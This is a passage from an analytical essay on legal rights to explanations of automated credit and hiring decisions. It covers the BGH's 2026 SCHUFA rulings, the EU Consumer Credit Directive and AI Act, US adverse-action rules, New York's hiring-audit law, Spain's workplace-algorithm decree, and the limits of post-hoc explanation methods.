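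The drawback is that somebody has to bring each case. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found for CK, and the case then went back to Vienna for judges there to apply the ruling. Few people would litigate that long over a phone contract. A lender that expects hardly anyone to sue can therefore claim secrecy too often at little risk.

People can find simple mistakes without any of this, because a separate part of the GDPR lets them obtain and check the data a company holds about them. If a clerk typed €14,000 instead of €41,000, the applicant could discover the error without an explanation of the formula, and even without having been refused.

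### The SCHUFA rulings

Credit bureaus also argued that they only calculate a score and the bank makes the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument in an earlier case about SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the outcome of a contract depends heavily on it. Applicants then had to show that the bank had relied on the score, which they usually knew nothing about. The appeal court in Nuremberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it was not enough to show that the score might have influenced the bank.

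On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on four claims against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, by the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026), describes one of them. In October 2023 a man received a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year. For enquiries from a single bank, his estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why. The appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was, but did not require it to reveal the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed to the BGH.

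n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that the BGH set aside the orders against SCHUFA and that all four cases must be heard again in Dresden. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants. According to the BGH, the right to an explanation exists only if a company relied heavily on the score when it decided whether to enter into, perform or end a contract.

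SCHUFA therefore won its appeals, but the BGH's reasoning will make it easier for people to win later cases. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to produce evidence that it was not. Pfitzer explains that the BGH relied on the principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice. The applicant, the bank and the bureau each know only part of what happened.

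With this presumption, the BGH departed from the stricter standards of six appeal courts, including the one in Nuremberg. It was also not persuaded by the argument that banks have a legal duty to check creditworthiness themselves, since such a duty does not show how much weight banks give a score in practice. This seems right, because an underwriter who must form her own view may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score.

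#### How much SCHUFA must explain

SCHUFA's letter had listed types of data, such as past defaults and length of credit history, and rated each one on a scale from "++" to "–". The BGH considered this inadequate for any score that had decided a contract. SCHUFA would have to explain how it arrives at each rating, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and why there are obvious discrepancies, such as very different scores for the same bank. It could not refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. In 2014, under an older law, the same court had let SCHUFA keep its weightings secret.

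*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Luis Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the judgments, SCHUFA's "general data" included date of birth and gender, and that SCHUFA sometimes used address data as well. The parties dispute how much each type of data affected the scores. If SCHUFA had to tell a woman that her sex lowered her score, she could object to the use of sex in scoring without having to find a mistake in her records.

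But the BGH found no right under the GDPR to an explanation of how informative a score is. Pfitzer explains that the right of access does not cover the scientific soundness of a scoring model. A refused borrower may therefore learn why her score is low without learning whether people with such scores usually repay their loans. She would need to know this to judge whether the bank had a good reason to rely on the score. Under design publicity, the bureau would publish this information as part of the system's measured performance.

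The court also found parts of the Dresden order too vague, because it was unclear which criteria influence a score "most strongly". The claimants will have to rewrite their requests, which is difficult because they do not know how many criteria the model has or how much each one counts.

A regional court in Bayreuth had earlier set a more concrete requirement. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), it ordered a credit bureau to disclose what a person's score would have been without each item of data. This is precise and easy to check, but it can mislead. A southern postcode adds nothing to the invented lender's score, so the southern applicant on €40,000 would learn that she scores 8 points with or without her postcode. She would conclude that her postcode made no difference, although a northern one would have got her the loan. To avoid misleading her, the lender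 would have to report the effect of changing an input as well as the effect of leaving it out.

#### Only after a refusal

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), the lawyer Beata Hubrig welcomes the new presumption, under which the court infers that a score caused a contract to fall through if this happened just after the score arrived. But she objects that a person who wants to know how SCHUFA rates her must wait until she has lost a loan or a flat. In her view, this turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage, and prevents citizens from scrutinising such systems before they are excluded.

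Someone about to look for a flat has good reason to share this complaint. She can check her data beforehand and, since March 2026, calculate SCHUFA's new score herself, but SCHUFA published that score voluntarily, without an order from the BGH. The objection about democratic scrutiny is harder to meet by widening the individual right. Even if everyone could demand an explanation at any time, each explanation would cover only one person's score, and somebody would still have to collect thousands of them to see how the system treats different groups.

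Germany also introduced a new statutory provision on scoring on 20 November 2026. In *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*, Katrin Blasek (2025) describes a 2024 draft that would have required credit bureaus to disclose information including the data they used, the weightings and the recipients of the scores. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that a later draft banned address data from scoring without exception. Such a ban does more than any explanation for people who think postcodes are not a legitimate ground, because a lender must drop the postcode bonus instead of describing it. But lawmakers must decide in advance which grounds are illegitimate, and they will not think of every proxy.

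### Laws written for borrowers

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may help refused borrowers more than the GDPR does. It applies from 20 November 2026, according to the Austrian parliament. If a lender's credit check involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the check, give her view to a member of staff, and request a review of the decision. She does not have to prove that software decided alone or that a bureau's score was decisive, and her claim is against the lender that refused her.

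iff (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, calls the extension to loans of under €200 probably the most important change, and thinks the directive could lead to more careful lending. It does not cover everything for which companies check credit scores. CK wanted a phone contract, so she would still have to rely on the GDPR.

The directive combines a decision explanation with a right of appeal. It can therefore provide usable reasons and some accountability, since a person at the lender has to answer. It does not require the lender to publish anything about how it treats the two ethnic groups.

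#### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. If it refuses her, it must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score" is not enough.

Under the official notes on the rules, a lender that uses a scoring system must name the factors that actually counted most, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan. It should list no more than four reasons, because a longer list is unlikely to help her. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she has lived at her address for too short a time.

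Under American law, the southern applicant on €40,000 would receive a different explanation from the counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested. If the lender used the earlier comparison with the average applicant, its letter would name the postcode. She would then know the ground she most needs to contest, but not that another €5,000 of income would have been enough, which the counterfactual would show. Requiring both explanations would make it harder for the lender to conceal a questionable ground or to leave the applicant with nothing useful to do.

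The American rule also keeps more of the model secret, since applicants learn the inputs but not their weights. That may be a sensible compromise for a model people could game. But the rule does little for group fairness, because each applicant sees only her own letter.

### Records for regulators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires much fuller disclosure, most of which goes to officials. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in hiring and welfare. Developers of these systems must write technical documentation covering the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, its training data, and its accuracy, including for particular groups. The system must also record events automatically while it runs.

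Regulators can demand this documentation. A lender that buys such a system receives instructions with some of the same information, and the public gets a short entry in an EU database. Loi and colleagues would want most of these facts published. Under the AI Act, a regulator could notice the gap between the invented lender's true positive rates and question the postcode bonus, but applicants would have to rely on it to do so.

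Disclosure to a regulator suits the demand for group fairness, which needs records that no single applicant has, and it avoids exposing trade secrets or personal data to competitors. It could also support accountability if the regulator has enough staff to read the documents and acts on what it finds. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, official warnings alone achieved little for years.

The Act also gives the person affected the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk system to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when a person makes the decision with the help of software, as when an underwriter approves the software's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, which makes it less important for borrowers than for people turned down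 for a job.

None of this has much effect yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of regulated products such as machinery.

Even then, the Act may not cover the invented lender, because its definition of an AI system excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If an underwriter wrote the formula by hand, the Act would not apply, however many people the formula excluded, even though the southern applicant would face the same postcode bonus. The GDPR and the credit laws don't make this distinction, which is an advantage for anyone who cares more about the decision than the technology behind it.

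### Audits that anyone can read

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows an employer to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses such a tool.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each group's rate by the highest one. If the invented lender used its formula to choose staff from the same thousand people, the ratio for group B would be 0.53. The lender would have to publish that ratio but could keep using the formula, since the law sets no minimum. Other laws might forbid the discrimination, and the published ratio would give a rejected candidate a reason to complain.

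The published ratio is one piece of what design publicity calls performance transparency. It serves the demand for group fairness, but only by one measure. It doesn't show how many good candidates the tool rejects in each group, because the law does not require disclosure of true positive rates. Candidates also would not learn which inputs the tool uses or why it rejected them.

Few employers seem to publish anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These numbers are hard to interpret because the law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not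 count.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. Most hiring tools may treat groups roughly equally, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them. Readers cannot tell which explanation is right from the published audits, because nobody knows what the missing ones would show.

Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A duty to publish does little good if organisations decide for themselves whether it applies to them and the authority rarely checks. A register of the tools that employers use would solve part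 of this problem, because outsiders could then tell whether an employer that had published no audit needed one.

### Telling employees in advance

Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026, requires employers to inform workers before any problem arises. According to Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, an employer must tell each worker in writing that it uses automated decision systems. If the systems help to decide matters such as pay, working hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the employer must also explain their guidelines, criteria and operating rules. The decree covers most jobs that last longer than four weeks, including those in the public sector.

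Employers must give new employees the information before they start work and tell all staff about a relevant change by the day it takes effect. If existing staff ask for the information, the employer must supply it within 30 working days. For some other terms of employment, the employer can simply refer the worker to a law or collective agreement, but for algorithms it must describe its own system.

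Suppose the invented lender scores its clerks to decide who gets a bonus. A Spanish clerk could learn the criteria before the first score, without having to show that a score had harmed her. She could then plan her work around them or object to any that seemed irrelevant. This is partial rule publication, limited to the people the rule affects. It helps meet the demand for usable reasons and gives staff specific criteria to dispute if they think the grounds are illegitimate.

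The decree does not require proof of consistent use or results for each group, so employees cannot tell from the disclosure whether the employer makes exceptions for its friends or pays smaller bonuses to women. An employee may also be afraid to complain. Since 2021, Spanish employers have had to inform works councils, which represent the staff, about the rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. A works council is better placed than a single employee to make the employer answer, because it can compare many people's experiences and raise an objection without exposing any of them.

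The decree helps only people who already have a job, because its duty depends on an employment relationship. A candidate rejected by screening software has to rely on data protection law instead. Rijo reports that the Spanish data protection agency recently told one company to carry out risk checks and arrange real human review before using an AI tool to screen job applications.

### Can software explain itself well enough for the law?

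Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that methods such as LIME and SHAP cannot provide what lawmakers expect from legal duties to explain when the two sides, such as a lender and an applicant, have opposing interests. The lender chooses the method and its settings, and each choice can lead to a different explanation, as with the three SHAP baselines discussed earlier. There is often no agreed standard by which the applicant could show that the explanation she received was wrong.

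The European judgment makes this difficulty worse because it requires a company to describe the principles it *actually applied*. If Savulescu, Babic and Cohen are right about methods that explain a black box afterwards, a bank that runs SHAP on a neural network and sends the applicant the result may give her a plausible reason that played no part in her refusal.

The courts have not required companies to use SHAP. The Court of Justice wants companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale or criteria behind a decision, and it expressly does not require a complex explanation of the algorithm. According to Pfitzer, the BGH would have SCHUFA explain how it rates and weighs types of data. SCHUFA's staff could write that explanation from what they know about the model they built, without using a separate program to estimate how it works. The technical objection therefore has little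 force when the model is a scorecard or a short formula.

The duty to explain still applies when a model's developers cannot describe how it treats people's data. A counterfactual can still be true of such a model, but it explains little about the principles behind a decision, and the judgment does not allow a company to use complexity as an excuse. If a lender cannot explain its neural network intelligibly and accurately, the natural conclusion is that it should not let the network refuse people on its own. Lenders would then be under legal pressure to use the readable models that Rudin recommends, even though no court has ordered anyone to use them.

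An explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. CK's bureau told her that it had weighted her data equally, but the score it sent her contradicted the refusal. She could see that something was wrong but not what had happened, and a better explanation from the same bureau would not have reassured her much. Someone with access to the actual calculation has to compare it with the bureau's explanation. In Europe, a judge or a data protection authority can do this, and a cryptographic proof could do part of the checking if the bureau had committed to its rule beforehand.
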